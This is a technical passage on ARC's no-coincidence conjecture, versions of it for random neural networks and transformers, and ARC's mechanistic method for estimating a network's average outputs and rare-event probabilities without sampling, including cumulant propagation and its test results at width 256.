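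Each round also makes the verifier slower. If each translation squares the length of its input, the exponent in the bound on V's running time doubles every round. Ten rounds would multiply the exponent by 1,024. In an earlier version, De Bona used a stronger assumption to get a much better bound. The better bound also required that the translations not slow down from round to round, which he admitted was quite optimistic.

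De Bona finds Reduction-Regularity reasonable because the translation can go through another problem, such as the satisfiability of logical formulas, which would probably remove whatever structure misled V. The compression test gives a reason to doubt this. Let L be the set of circuits that pass the compression test but lack P. Any fast translation that lengthens circuits by more than a fixed number of bits produces only circuits that compress. All the translated circuits without P are then in L, so the error rate does not fall. Going through another problem does not help, because two fast translations in a row are still a fast translation. For this L, the assumption could hold only if the translation hardly lengthens the circuit or takes longer than the test's time limit.

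De Bona is inclined to think the conjecture is false, but he says that proving it false should be hard, because a refutation would show that NP and coNP are different.

### What a conditional refutation would need

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation of the conjecture, even one that depends on unproved assumptions. A conditional refutation is the more realistic goal for sceptics. It would show that every V fails if some widely accepted assumption, at least as strong as NP ≠ coNP, is true.

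The natural approach is to suppose that some V meets both conditions and use it to certify that any given circuit C has P. The first step is to disguise C as a circuit C* that looks random and has P exactly when C does. If C has P, some advice makes V accept C*. If C lacks P, V should usually reject C*, as it does with random circuits. Advice strings that make V accept many different disguises of C would therefore be strong evidence that C has P. It would be almost as surprising as NP = coNP if every circuit with P had short evidence of this kind.

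The weak point is the claim that V usually rejects C* when C lacks P. An obfuscator hides the origin of C* only from fast algorithms that do not have the obfuscator's random choices. V can receive those choices as advice and immediately tell from them that C* is not a random circuit. The conjecture allows V to accept C* for that reason.

A perfect obfuscator would produce the same distribution of outputs for any two equivalent circuits of the same size. Two sets of random choices, one for each circuit, that led to the same output would then certify that the circuits were equivalent, and NP would equal coNP. Canetti and colleagues credit this result to Goldwasser and Rothblum. Unless NP equals coNP, the obfuscator would therefore have to be imperfect and still leave V, with any advice, unable to tell most obfuscated circuits without P from random ones.

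Ilango and Lombardi (2025), in *Cryptography meets worst-case complexity*, argue that obfuscation can be a general way to turn assumptions about the hardest cases of a problem into conclusions about average cases. A refutation that assumes NP ≠ coNP needs such a step, because the assumption concerns the hardest circuits, while V is allowed to fail on 1% of random ones. For this to work, the obfuscator's random choices must not reveal the disguise.

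## Versions of the conjecture for neural networks

The conjecture about reversible circuits has little direct bearing on the trained networks that ARC wants to explain. A reversible circuit sends different inputs to different outputs, while a language model may predict the same next word after many different texts. Property P concerns every input, whereas a network's loss is an average that a few bad inputs hardly change.

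Translating networks into circuits doesn't help much. A reversible circuit with enough spare wires can do a network's arithmetic, and one could build it to have P exactly when the network never produces a certain output, as C′ has P exactly when D is unsatisfiable. But V can accept every circuit of this kind because the circuit's last gates undo its first ones, so acceptance would give no information about the network.

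A useful version therefore has to be stated directly for neural networks. It needs a random baseline, a way to draw random networks whose outputs on different inputs look independent, so that we can calculate what would happen by chance. It also needs a property that is extremely rare among those networks. ARC's early attempts with ordinary Boolean circuits failed partly because many random circuits have constant outputs, and some kinds of random neural network have nearly the same problem.

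### How correlations travel through a random network

In a paper from October 2025, revised in January 2026, Dunbar and Aaronson looked for a suitable baseline. Their networks have n neurons in each layer. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by random weights from a normal distribution and adds up the results to get a number z. It then outputs σ(z), where σ is a fixed activation function. The sums have no constant terms, and the scale of the weights keeps the variance of z at 1 in every layer.

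Suppose we run the same network on two inputs, and a given neuron has value z₁ on one and z₂ on the other. Over the random choice of weights, z₁ and z₂ have covariance k, which is also their correlation because both have variance 1. At the output, the two values look unrelated if k is near 0 and are nearly equal if k is near 1.

For inputs made of 1s and −1s, the value of k in the first layer is the share of positions where the inputs agree minus the share where they differ. In each later layer, the covariance of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to the average of σ(z₁)σ(z₂) over the neurons of the layer before. A very wide layer has so many neurons that this average is close to its expected value, which depends only on k. The correlation in the next layer is therefore

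M(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

where z₁ and z₂ are normal variables with correlation k. Repeating M gives the correlation after any number of layers.

Dunbar and Aaronson analyse M with Hermite polynomials, a sequence that begins 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z. The usual activations can be written as a weighted sum of them:

σ(z) = a₀ + a₁z + a₂(z² − 1) + a₃(z³ − 3z) + …

If z₁ and z₂ have correlation k, the product of two different Hermite polynomials, one in z₁ and the other in z₂, averages to 0. The product of the polynomial of degree m with itself averages to m!·k^m. All the cross terms in E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] therefore vanish, leaving

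M(k) = w₀ + w₁k + w₂k² + w₃k³ + …, with w_m = m!·a_m² / E[σ(z)²].

The weights w_m are never negative, and they add up to 1 because M(1) = 1.

The constant a₀ is the Gaussian mean of σ, the average of σ(z) when z is a standard normal variable. If a₀ is not 0, then M(0) = w₀ is positive, and two inputs that are uncorrelated in one layer become correlated in the next. If a₀ is 0, uncorrelated inputs stay uncorrelated.

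Other correlations then shrink as well, as long as σ is not linear. With w₀ = 0, |M(k)| is at most w₁|k| + w₂|k|² + …, and some of the weight is on the squared or higher terms. For any nonzero k strictly between −1 and 1, this sum is smaller than |k|, so the correlation gets closer to 0 in every layer. A linear activation σ(z) = az has all its weight on w₁, so M(k) = k and the correlation stays the same.

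Dunbar and Aaronson's main result is that a wide and deep enough random network has nearly independent outputs exactly when its activation is nonlinear and has mean 0 under a Gaussian distribution. This holds for any set of inputs in which none is a multiple of another.

### tanh, ReLU and shifted ReLU

The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), its mean over standard Gaussian inputs is 0. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, so its mean over the same inputs is positive, 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40. Subtracting this mean gives a shifted ReLU with mean 0.

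| Activation | Gaussian mean | Correlation 0 becomes | Correlation 0.5 becomes | Limit after many layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| ReLU | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Shifted ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |

In a ReLU network, two unrelated inputs have correlation 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. In a very deep network, nearly all inputs give nearly the same output up to scale. The network therefore produces very few patterns of signs, and it would be no surprise if it never produced a particular one.

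The shift only subtracts a constant from each neuron's output, but it greatly changes the network's behaviour at random initialisation because the next layer has no constant terms in its sums to cancel it.

The theorem applies equally to tanh and shifted ReLU, but small correlations shrink by only 7% per layer with tanh, compared with 27% with shifted ReLU. A correlation of 0.5 takes more than fifty layers to fall below 0.01 with tanh and about sixteen with shifted ReLU.

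Separating similar inputs takes more layers. Two strings of n signs that differ in one position start with a correlation of 1 − 2/n. With tanh, the gap between the correlation and 1 grows by at most 18% per layer, so the number of layers needed to separate the strings grows in proportion to log n.

### Where the approximation stops

The calculation is exact only in the limit of infinite width. For finite networks, Dunbar and Aaronson rely on a perturbative expansion that Roberts, Yaida and Hanin developed. It starts from the normal distribution that describes infinitely wide networks and adds corrections in powers of 1/n. The expansion keeps the set of inputs fixed as the width grows, but Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture involves 2^n inputs at once, and the expansion doesn't show that the corrections stay small for that many inputs.

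Dunbar and Aaronson also acknowledge that their result is limited to a polynomially small dependence between outputs, meaning one that shrinks like a power of 1/n. An exponentially small dependence may require exponentially wide networks. Gay and colleagues proved that the dependence is exponentially small for random reversible circuits of polynomial size.

This matters because the events are exponentially rare. If a network has 100 outputs, two independent inputs both give all-negative outputs with probability 4^−100, or about 10^−60. A bound that allows errors of 1% is useless for an event that rare.

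The errors are real as well as hard to bound. Even for unrelated inputs, the values in a layer of n neurons have a chance correlation of around 1/√n, which is 0.1 for n = 100. If the values in the last hidden layer have correlation k, the probability that both outputs are all negative is

(1/4 + arcsin(k)/(2π))^n.

For n = 100, this is about 480 times the value for independent inputs when k = 0.1, and about 1/700 of it when k = −0.1. Positive and negative correlations are about equally common, but the increases far outweigh the decreases, so all-negative outputs tend to come in clusters.

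### Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture

Dunbar and Aaronson's Conjecture 5.1 is about random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, n neurons per hidden layer, and depth proportional to log n. The surprising property is that no input made of 1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. The two conditions on V are the same as in ARC's version. They are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true, but they propose it as the correct analogue of ARC's conjecture for neural networks.

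The property is too common for this. Call an input a hit if every output is negative. Reversing the sign of every weight that feeds a particular output flips that output's sign and gives a network that is just as likely as the original. So for any input, all 2^n patterns of output signs are equally likely, and the chance of a hit is exactly 2^−n. Since there are 2^n inputs, the average number of hits is exactly one, whatever the width or depth of the network.

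If the outputs were independent, the probability of no hits would be (1 − 2^−n)^(2^n), or about 37%. V has to accept every network with no hits, so it could not reject 99% of random networks. ARC's conjecture would have the same problem with 2n wires instead of 3n, because a random shuffle would also have one exception on average.

Dependence between outputs could rescue the conjecture only if it gave almost every network exactly one hit. For the two conditions to be compatible, at most 1% of networks can have no hits. Since the average is one, at most 1% could then have two or more, and at least 98% would have exactly one. The clustering has the opposite effect. If some networks have many hits and the average is still one, more networks must have none, so the true share with no hits is probably above 37%.

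The symmetry of tanh causes a smaller problem. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) and the networks have no constant terms, reversing the sign of an input reverses the sign of the output, so the outputs for x and −x are completely dependent at any depth. The theorem avoids this by excluding inputs that are multiples of each other, but the conjecture's set of inputs consists entirely of pairs x and −x. This barely affects the count, because there are half as many independent cases and each is twice as likely to contain a hit. The probability of no hits is still about 37%.

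We could also apply the 99% condition only to random networks that lack the property, as De Bona does for circuits. This would remove the contradiction, but V would still have to accept the random networks that have no hits, which are more than a third of the total, and reject nearly all the rest. Most of the networks with no hits have none by luck, so the advice would have to certify a property that usually holds for no reason. As Hilton says of P, a property this common would not be an outrageous coincidence.

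### A repaired version

A simple repair is to require only the first n/2 outputs to be negative. The chance of a hit is then 2^(−n/2), and the average number of hits is 2^(n/2), or about 34 million for n = 50. If the outputs were independent, the probability of no hits would be roughly e^(−2^(n/2)), which is about one in 2^48,000,000 for n = 50.

To count as an outrageous coincidence, the property must also be too rare for us to expect any network to have it by luck. The weights in Dunbar and Aaronson's networks are real numbers, so there are infinitely many networks, and a network's size is undefined until we fix a precision. With 16 bits per weight, a network with 100 layers of 50 × 50 weights takes four million bits to specify. There are at most 2^4,000,000 such networks, far too few to expect one to have the property by luck.

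As with circuits, this estimate is too low because some networks have the property for a simple reason. For example, if the weights for one of the first n/2 outputs are the negatives of those for another, the two outputs always have opposite signs, so there are no hits. The advice could just name the two outputs.

The repaired version still needs wider hidden layers. With n = 100, a correlation of 0.1 makes two inputs about 22 times as likely to both give the required 50 negative outputs as they would be if independent. If the hidden layers had a million neurons instead of 100, typical chance correlations would be around 0.001 and the increase would be only about 3%. In general, the width should grow faster than n², and the network's size can still be polynomial.

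The other is the depth, which Dunbar and Aaronson specify only up to a constant factor. If two inputs differ in one of 100 positions, their correlation is still about 0.9 after ten tanh layers, so changing that position reverses the sign of only about one output in seven. A search that changes one position at a time could therefore make gradual progress towards a hit. If such a search nearly always succeeded, V could run it and reject whenever it found a hit, and the conjecture would be true for an uninteresting reason. A deeper network, in which a single change scrambles all the outputs, would be a better choice.

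Even with these changes, the conjecture would be about random networks and a property that nobody trains for, rather than low loss. It would still be closer to practice than the version about reversible circuits.

### A version for transformers

A commenter on the Alignment Research Center (ARC) post suggested a more direct version, in which low loss is itself the surprising property. The commenter also thought ARC should try to show that its abstract conjecture implies the result it wants about neural networks, or is even equivalent to it.

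The proposal is a rough sketch about transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It starts with a computable process that generates random text with much less entropy than uniformly random characters, so the text is partly predictable. A transformer T has the property if its average loss in predicting this text is low. The two conditions on V are the same as before, and V must be deterministic.

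V can ignore the advice and test T directly, provided it uses enough texts to separate transformers with low loss from random ones, whose loss should be much higher. The commenter noted that a few texts cannot refute a claim about an average, but V only has to tell these two kinds of transformer apart.

The test has to work for every transformer with low loss, including any that happen to do badly on the chosen texts. Suppose that the loss always lies between 0 and 1 and that a transformer takes s bits to write down. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given transformer's average loss on N random texts differs from its true average by more than 0.1 is at most 2e^(−0.02N). There are at most 2^s transformers of this size, so if N is more than about 35(s + 1), the chance that this happens for at least one of them is below 1. Some set of N texts therefore gives an average loss within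 0.1 of the true average for all of them.

V would also have to find such a set without using randomness. Most complexity theorists believe that fast deterministic algorithms can replace randomized ones for problems like this. If they are right, and a fast algorithm can generate the texts, V can measure the loss accurately enough without any advice. The transformer version would then be true whether or not low loss has a reason, as was the case for ARC's first version, about Boolean circuits.

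One difficulty is that the sketch leaves several terms undefined. "Low" needs a threshold far enough below the loss of random transformers. "99% of transformers" needs a distribution, and Dunbar and Aaronson's result shows how much the choice of activation can matter. "Polynomial" is meaningful only for a family of transformers of growing size, so the text process would have to grow with them.

The process is the hardest part to define. A computable process may be too slow for V to run, and for real text there is no known process, only a large collection of examples. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists a way to handle such distributions as one of the ingredients ARC's plan needs. These distributions are often defined only implicitly, through many data points. If we define the property as low loss on a fixed collection of texts that V can access, V can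 calculate the loss directly.

It is also unclear what the advice should contain. Another commenter doubted that explanations of low loss would be very informative, since most of a language model's success comes from knowing a vast number of facts. An ARC researcher replied that an explanation would also contain such regularities, for example that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". ARC's best guess at the time was that an explanation would be something like a model of the distribution of the network's internal values, and that this model would learn the regularities as the network does. The conjecture allows the advice to be as long as the network, which already stores the facts in its weights, so the advice could be long enough to include them.

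As with triangles in graphs, limiting V's running time would do more to make the question interesting than limiting the advice. For transformers, V would need to confirm the low loss with less computation than it takes to measure the loss by running the network on enough texts.

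## Estimating a network's behaviour without sampling

Under the no-coincidence conjecture, reasons exist, but the conjecture doesn't cover how to find or use them. In 2025 ARC adopted the measurable goal of estimating a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

### Why ARC changed direction

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had been trying to define a good explanation through formal requirements, such as a low total in surprise accounting. Hilton said in the October 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* that this made some progress, but that it was always confusing why any particular requirement was necessary. Defining an explanation instead as whatever allows an algorithm to make good estimates makes its purpose clear from the start. ARC's *Competing with sampling* adds that ARC previously had no benchmark for its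 methods, but can now compare them with sampling, by experiment or by proof.

Experiments on language models also led ARC towards simpler problems. In 2024 Hilton and Gabriel Wu tried to estimate how often small transformers, with one to four layers, would rank a particular unlikely token (a word or part of a word) first. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The best of their methods that used the model's internal values split the final values from each run into two parts and recombined parts from different runs, turning N runs into about N² artificial ones. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more common and then corrects for the change. A trained model contains a lot of structure that an estimator would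 have to find, so ARC went back to networks with random weights, which have almost none.

ARC still expects methods that use a network's structure to outperform sampling eventually. In its example, a program checks a model's outputs and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and someone has learned from the internals of the model and the program that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then (10^−6)³ = 10^−18. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find one, while about three million runs are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities.

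The saving depends on the conditions being independent. If the third condition always held whenever the first two did, the true probability would be 10^−12, a million times higher than the estimate, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake. Evidence of independence therefore has to come from the structure of the model and the program.

### The matching sampling principle

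ARC's belief that this works in general is the matching sampling principle. Let M be an architecture, a family of functions with adjustable numbers θ. Each function M_θ takes a context c and an input x, both random strings of bits, and returns a number. We want its average over x for a given c. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an advice string π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, with which G meets three requirements at every tolerance ε > 0:

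- **Time.** G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most a constant factor longer than 1/ε² runs of M_θ.
- **Accuracy.** The squared error of G, averaged over c, is at most ε² times the average over c of the variance of M_θ(c, x).
- **Method.** G is mechanistic.

The accuracy bound is the error from averaging 1/ε² random samples, so G must do at least as well as sampling in about the same time. The context prevents G from copying the answer from π, because π is too short to contain a separate answer for every context.

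"Mechanistic" means roughly what Christiano and colleagues called deductive in 2022, and it still has no formal definition. Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of estimating a function's average over the numbers up to 2^30. The function equals 1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Suppose its values at 1,000 random numbers add up to 40. A sampler would estimate the average as 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator that starts by guessing 0 for every number would change its guess only for the 1,000 it has checked, and return 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. If the values behave like coin flips, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of 0, so the mechanistic estimate is much better. A mechanistic estimator may therefore choose at random what to check, as long as it does not generalise from the results without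 a reason.

The principle also has an average-case form, with no θ and no advice. The numbers that define the function are part of the random context, so G has to match sampling only on average over random instances. For neural networks, the context is a list of random weights. This form is a much bolder claim for random computer programs that must stop within a fixed time. Every such program has some chance of being drawn, so G must approach the right answer for all of them as ε shrinks, and it must find any structure without advice.

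For trained networks, ARC has a "train and explain" version, which requires that a suitable π can be found, not just that one exists. Every training algorithm must have a matching algorithm that writes π, using the same random choices as the training and taking about as long. G has to match sampling on average over those choices.

The intuition behind all these versions is that an algorithm that uses structure to choose what to check should do no worse than one that checks at random. ARC considers a circuit with 100 input bits whose output depends only on the first ten, and otherwise looks random. Those ten bits have 1,024 possible values. If π identifies the ten bits, G can run the circuit on 512 of the 1,024 cases and assume an average of 1/2 for the others, which gives a mean squared error of 1/8,192. Averaging 512 random samples gives an error of 1/2,048. G's error is only four times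 smaller, although its advantage would be larger with either fewer or more runs. Cases like this are why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. It expects much larger gains for networks with more structure, which should include trained networks.

### How the principle relates to the conjecture

The no-coincidence conjecture and the principle both come from the belief that a short string can point to the reason for any surprising behaviour. ARC partly justifies the limit on π's length by arguing that an object with far more structure than its own size would be an outrageous coincidence. The conjecture is about judging whether a reversible circuit has one extremely rare property, while the principle is about estimating a number, for every architecture, within a strict time limit. The conjecture is also mathematically precise. The principle cannot be proved or refuted in general until someone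 defines "mechanistic", but ARC can test it on particular architectures.

Neither the principle nor the conjecture seems to imply the other. Suppose that the principle is true, and use G to estimate how often a reversible circuit turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n zeros. If the circuit has property P, this never happens, so the variance is 0 and G must return 0 when given good advice. A verifier that accepts whenever G returns 0 would therefore accept every circuit with property P for some advice. But it might not reject 99% of random circuits whatever the advice, as the conjecture requires, because the principle guarantees only that some advice works. The principle does not limit what G returns when the advice is false, and ARC allows G to rely on claims in π that it cannot check.

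Good advice would not be enough either. For a random circuit, the true frequency is about 2^−n, and the allowed error after N runs is about 2^(−n/2)/√N. So G is allowed to return 0 for a random circuit too, unless N is at least about 2^n, which is more runs than a verifier has time for.

A verifier for the conjecture only accepts or rejects, so it need not estimate a circuit's average output. The compression test could turn out to be such a verifier, and it gives no estimate. The average-case form of the principle is even further from the conjecture because it uses no advice. Success with random networks would show that ARC has a good estimate for networks without structure, which it needs before it can say what difference structure makes. It would not be evidence that every structured network has an explanation.

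### Cumulant propagation in a random network

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied the average-case problem for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks of fully connected layers. Their main examples have L hidden layers of n ReLU neurons each. The weights are random, with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are n independent standard normal variables. The algorithm uses the weights of one network to estimate its average output over all inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson instead fixed the inputs and varied the weights.

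The algorithm describes the distribution of values in each layer by cumulants, and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's without running the network on any input, much as covariance propagation does for the gates of a circuit. κ(X) is a mean and κ(X, Y) is a covariance, or a variance if X and Y are the same variable. Cumulants of order three and above are all 0 for a normal distribution, so these higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal. The average of any product of variables is a sum of products of cumulants, with one term for each way of dividing the variables into groups. For example, E[XYZ] has five terms.

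**The matrix step.** Each neuron first computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, Z_i = Σ_a W_ia X_a. Cumulants pass through sums exactly:

κ(Z_i, Z_j) = Σ_a Σ_b W_ia W_jb κ(X_a, X_b),

and an order-k cumulant uses k weights in the same way. Summing many terms with random weights also brings the distribution closer to normal. The covariance of two different neurons is largely a sum of n terms with random signs, each containing two weights of size about 1/√n, so it comes to about √n × 1/n = 1/√n. With three different neurons, each term has three weights, and the total is about 1/n. Each further order is smaller by another factor of √n, so in a wide network the algorithm can ignore all cumulants above some order K.

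**The activation step.** ReLU is not linear, so this step needs an approximation. For each neuron, the algorithm expands the activation σ in Hermite polynomials, centred on that neuron's estimated mean and variance. If the Z values are jointly normal, then

Cov(σ(Z_i), σ(Z_j)) = c₁(i)c₁(j)·Cov(Z_i, Z_j) + ½·c₂(i)c₂(j)·Cov(Z_i, Z_j)² + …

where c_k(i) is the average of the k-th derivative of σ over the distribution of Z_i. For ReLU, c₁ is the probability that Z_i is positive. Take two neurons with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1. Then c₁ = 1/2 and c₂ ≈ 0.40, so the first term is 0.025 and the second is 0.0008. The algorithm can keep the first term and drop the rest, and the loss becomes smaller as the network gets wider.

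Repeated neurons need a correction. With i = j, the same formula should give the variance of a single neuron's output, but the covariance of Z_i with itself is its variance, 1, which does not shrink as the network gets wider. The terms are 0.25, 0.080, 0, 0.007 and so on, adding up to about 0.341. Keeping only the first would make the variance 27% too low at any width, and this error would carry into the next layer's estimates.

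For the variance, the remedy is to calculate E[σ(Z_i)²] − E[σ(Z_i)]² directly. Both averages involve only one neuron, and for ReLU they have exact formulas, which here give 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. For higher orders, Wu and colleagues rewrite any cumulant that repeats a neuron as a combination of cumulants of powers, in which no neuron is repeated. For example,

κ(X_i, X_i, X_j) = κ(X_i², X_j) − 2κ(X_i)κ(X_i, X_j).

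The square X_i² is just another function of Z_i, so the algorithm can expand it in Hermite polynomials like any other activation.

Some cumulants above order K are also too large to ignore. In κ(Z_i, Z_i, Z_j, Z_j), the weights appear as squares, so the terms don't cancel. The cumulant is about 1/n, as large as a third-order cumulant of three different neurons. When K is odd, the algorithm therefore also tracks one number, the sum of the cumulants of order K + 1 in which the neurons come in pairs. For K = 1, this is the sum of the variances.

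For K = 2, the whole method is short:

1. Start with mean 0 and variance 1 for every input, and covariance 0 for every pair.
2. Apply the weights. The vector of means μ becomes Wμ, and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ.
3. For each neuron, calculate the mean and variance of ReLU(Z_i) exactly, as if Z_i were normal.
4. For each pair of neurons, multiply their covariance by the probability that Z_i is positive and the probability that Z_j is positive.
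5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each hidden layer, apply the final weights, and return the means.

### What the theorem guarantees

Wu and colleagues proved that tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/n^K. For K = 2, most of the computation is multiplying n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations with the ordinary method. Running the network once takes about n² operations, so the same amount of computation would allow about n sampling runs, giving an error of order 1/n instead of 1/n².

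Higher orders take more computation, because there are n^K cumulants of order K. For orders three and above, the algorithm can store them in a factorised form with only about n^(K−1) numbers, without changing the result. The running time is then of order n^K. To reach a mean squared error of ε², this version needs time of order n/ε², while sampling needs n²/ε². The algorithm is faster by a factor of n, and by up to n² when ε² is a whole power of 1/n, since K must be a whole number.

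The theorem assumes that the depth stays fixed while the width grows, and it measures error as an average over random normal weights. The activations must be polynomials, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues expect the proof to extend to more general activations. The target error must be at most of order 1/n², but it may not shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n. For larger errors, the guarantee is only that the method matches sampling. The constant factors also grow with depth and could cancel the advantage over sampling at realistic widths, so the experiments matter as much as the theorem.

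### Results at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks of up to 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With 2 hidden layers of width 256, sampling would need about 1,000 times as much computation to match the error of the factorised versions. With 4 hidden layers, it would need 10 to 100 times as much. With 8 hidden layers, the factorised versions became worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly than chance would, was only 1 to 10 times better than plain sampling.

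Without the corrections for repeated neurons, the error stopped falling as the width increased, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling. Networks with two other activations, tanh and a smooth variant of ReLU, gave similar results.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations, leaving out those the code repeats because it stores symmetric tables of cumulants in full. In running time, the method still beat sampling with 2 hidden layers, but its relative performance was generally worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this mostly to a small share of the operations that run in slow Python code, and expect better programming to close most of the gap. That is plausible, but the factors of 10 to 1,000 apply to an efficient implementation that does not exist yet.

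ARC cares most about probabilities too small to measure by sampling, because a rare failure can become common when a model is given new kinds of input. To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues took networks with 4 hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. With K = 3, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Plain sampling with that many samples is worse than guessing 0 when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The method's relative error was still under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, or about 1 in 570,000.

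Cumulant propagation remained more accurate than all the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below the sampling limit. Below that, no method was much better than guessing 0. One alternative used samples to fit a normal distribution to the input of the final function, but did worse because it missed the third-order cumulants, which affect the tails. Another estimated those cumulants from samples and did better, but cumulant propagation estimated them more accurately.

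**Distillation.** The estimates are differentiable, so they can replace samples in training. Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, both with 4 hidden layers. They treated the two networks as a single larger one and used K = 2 to estimate the average squared difference between their outputs. Over 256 steps, the student learned well but slightly less efficiently than with stochastic gradient descent, which used 36 samples per step for similar computation.

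The guarantees cover only random weights, and training makes the student's weights less random. Wu and colleagues also suggest that the estimate's error is a consistent bias, while sampling errors tend to cancel over many steps. The test is not very favourable to the method, because the method's main strength is at large widths.

### Random halfspaces, formulas and permanents

ARC has applied similar ideas to other random problems. The simplest is to estimate, given k random directions v₁, …, v_k in n dimensions, the probability that a random point x has a non-negative dot product with all of them. Each direction defines a halfspace, so this probability is the fraction of the space that lies in all k halfspaces. It is also the probability that every neuron of a one-layer ReLU network with random weights is active on a random input.

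The algorithm starts with the constant function 1 and multiplies in one halfspace at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with its best low-degree polynomial approximation, because the exact function would soon become too complicated to store. Finally, it calculates the polynomial's average exactly. For two directions with correlation 0.1, a degree-one polynomial gives 1/4 + 0.1/(2π) ≈ 0.26592, and the exact answer is 1/4 + arcsin(0.1)/(2π) ≈ 0.26594.

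The hard part is making the method fast. Treating each approximation as an ordinary regression would take time proportional to 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² for sampling. The Alignment Research Center matched sampling's running time, up to logarithmic factors, by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials.

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) presented this as part of a more general method for estimating the average of a product of random functions. Each step multiplies in one factor exactly, then simplifies the result by keeping the parts most likely to matter once the remaining factors are multiplied in. The distribution of those factors is known, so ARC can calculate which parts will be most useful on average.

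Random #3-SAT, the problem of counting the assignments that satisfy a random logical formula whose clauses have three variables each, has the same form. Each clause rules out one assignment in eight. If one clause contains a variable and another contains its negation, no assignment violates both, so the two clauses leave exactly 75% of assignments, compared with (7/8)² ≈ 77% if they were independent. The algorithm has to account for many such dependencies between clauses. For both halfspaces and #3-SAT, ARC's methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

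Permanents have been harder. If every entry of a matrix is 1 or −1 at random, the terms of the permanent are uncorrelated, so an estimator can easily beat sampling by calculating a few terms and taking the others to be 0. But the terms for a random matrix of 0s and 1s are correlated, and ARC's method for these permanents is still further behind sampling than in the other two problems.

These problems need no advice because everything in them is random. Working on them gives ARC ways to simplify a long calculation without losing the parts that matter, but it does not test whether advice can describe structure.

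### What is missing for deep, narrow and trained networks

Cumulant propagation becomes less accurate with depth because each layer adds error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows like (L/n)^K, and their experiments roughly agree. With K = 4, doubling the number of layers L would make the error 16 times larger. Sampling error, measured relative to the variance of the output, does not grow with depth. Wu and colleagues believe a method exists that avoids cumulant propagation's growth in error, but leave it to future work. ARC has opened a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

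In a narrow network, the higher-order cumulants are not small, so increasing K can make the estimate worse. Sampling always improves with more runs, at any width. Wu and colleagues do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when the width is fixed and the required error goes to 0.

Estimation without sampling is also an unsolved problem for networks that reuse weights, such as recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step. The weights at different steps are then not independent, and interesting structure is far more likely to arise by chance. ARC thinks solving the problem for random recurrent networks might be major progress towards the full principle, because such networks can carry out any computation.

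The most important gap is between random and trained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's announcement of the May 2026 paper, compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the step to trained networks should be much harder.

The first trained case ARC has studied is a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the final weights are trained. Cumulant propagation may not work here, because training could make the high-order cumulants the largest. In ARC's solution, π contains the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, which fit within the allowed length if the hidden layer is wide enough. The average output is then an infinite sum of terms built from these coefficients. ARC can add up enough of the terms by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but as of late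 2025 it had no complete method for more moderate widths.

For trained networks in general, ARC hopes to treat the weights as a typical draw from a more structured distribution, so that an average-case method would work on them. The advice would describe that distribution, probably through some kind of compression. For example, a short program containing the rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed could in principle reproduce the network AlphaZero. But running it would mean repeating the whole training, so useful advice would also need longer programs that run faster.

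It may be impossible to find such advice from the finished weights alone, because an obfuscator could hide a network's structure just as it could hide a circuit's. ARC therefore wants to record the structure as it forms during training. Winer admits that ARC does not yet have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and says that continued failure to find one would be a huge red flag.

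Real data is harder to handle because its distribution is known only through examples, a difficulty that also affects the transformer version of the conjecture. Winer's answer is that an estimator may learn about the data from samples as long as it analyses the model mechanistically, since training might have shaped the model to mislead, while the natural world was not trained this way. For example, suppose the input is a single normal variable with variance 1 and unknown mean, and we want to know how often it exceeds 3. We can estimate the mean from samples and calculate the probability from that, or use the fraction of samples that exceed 3. If the true mean is 0 and there are many samples, the first method has a mean squared error about 70 times smaller.

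This advantage comes from assuming the right family of distributions. For real text, someone would first have to choose a family that fits, and ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

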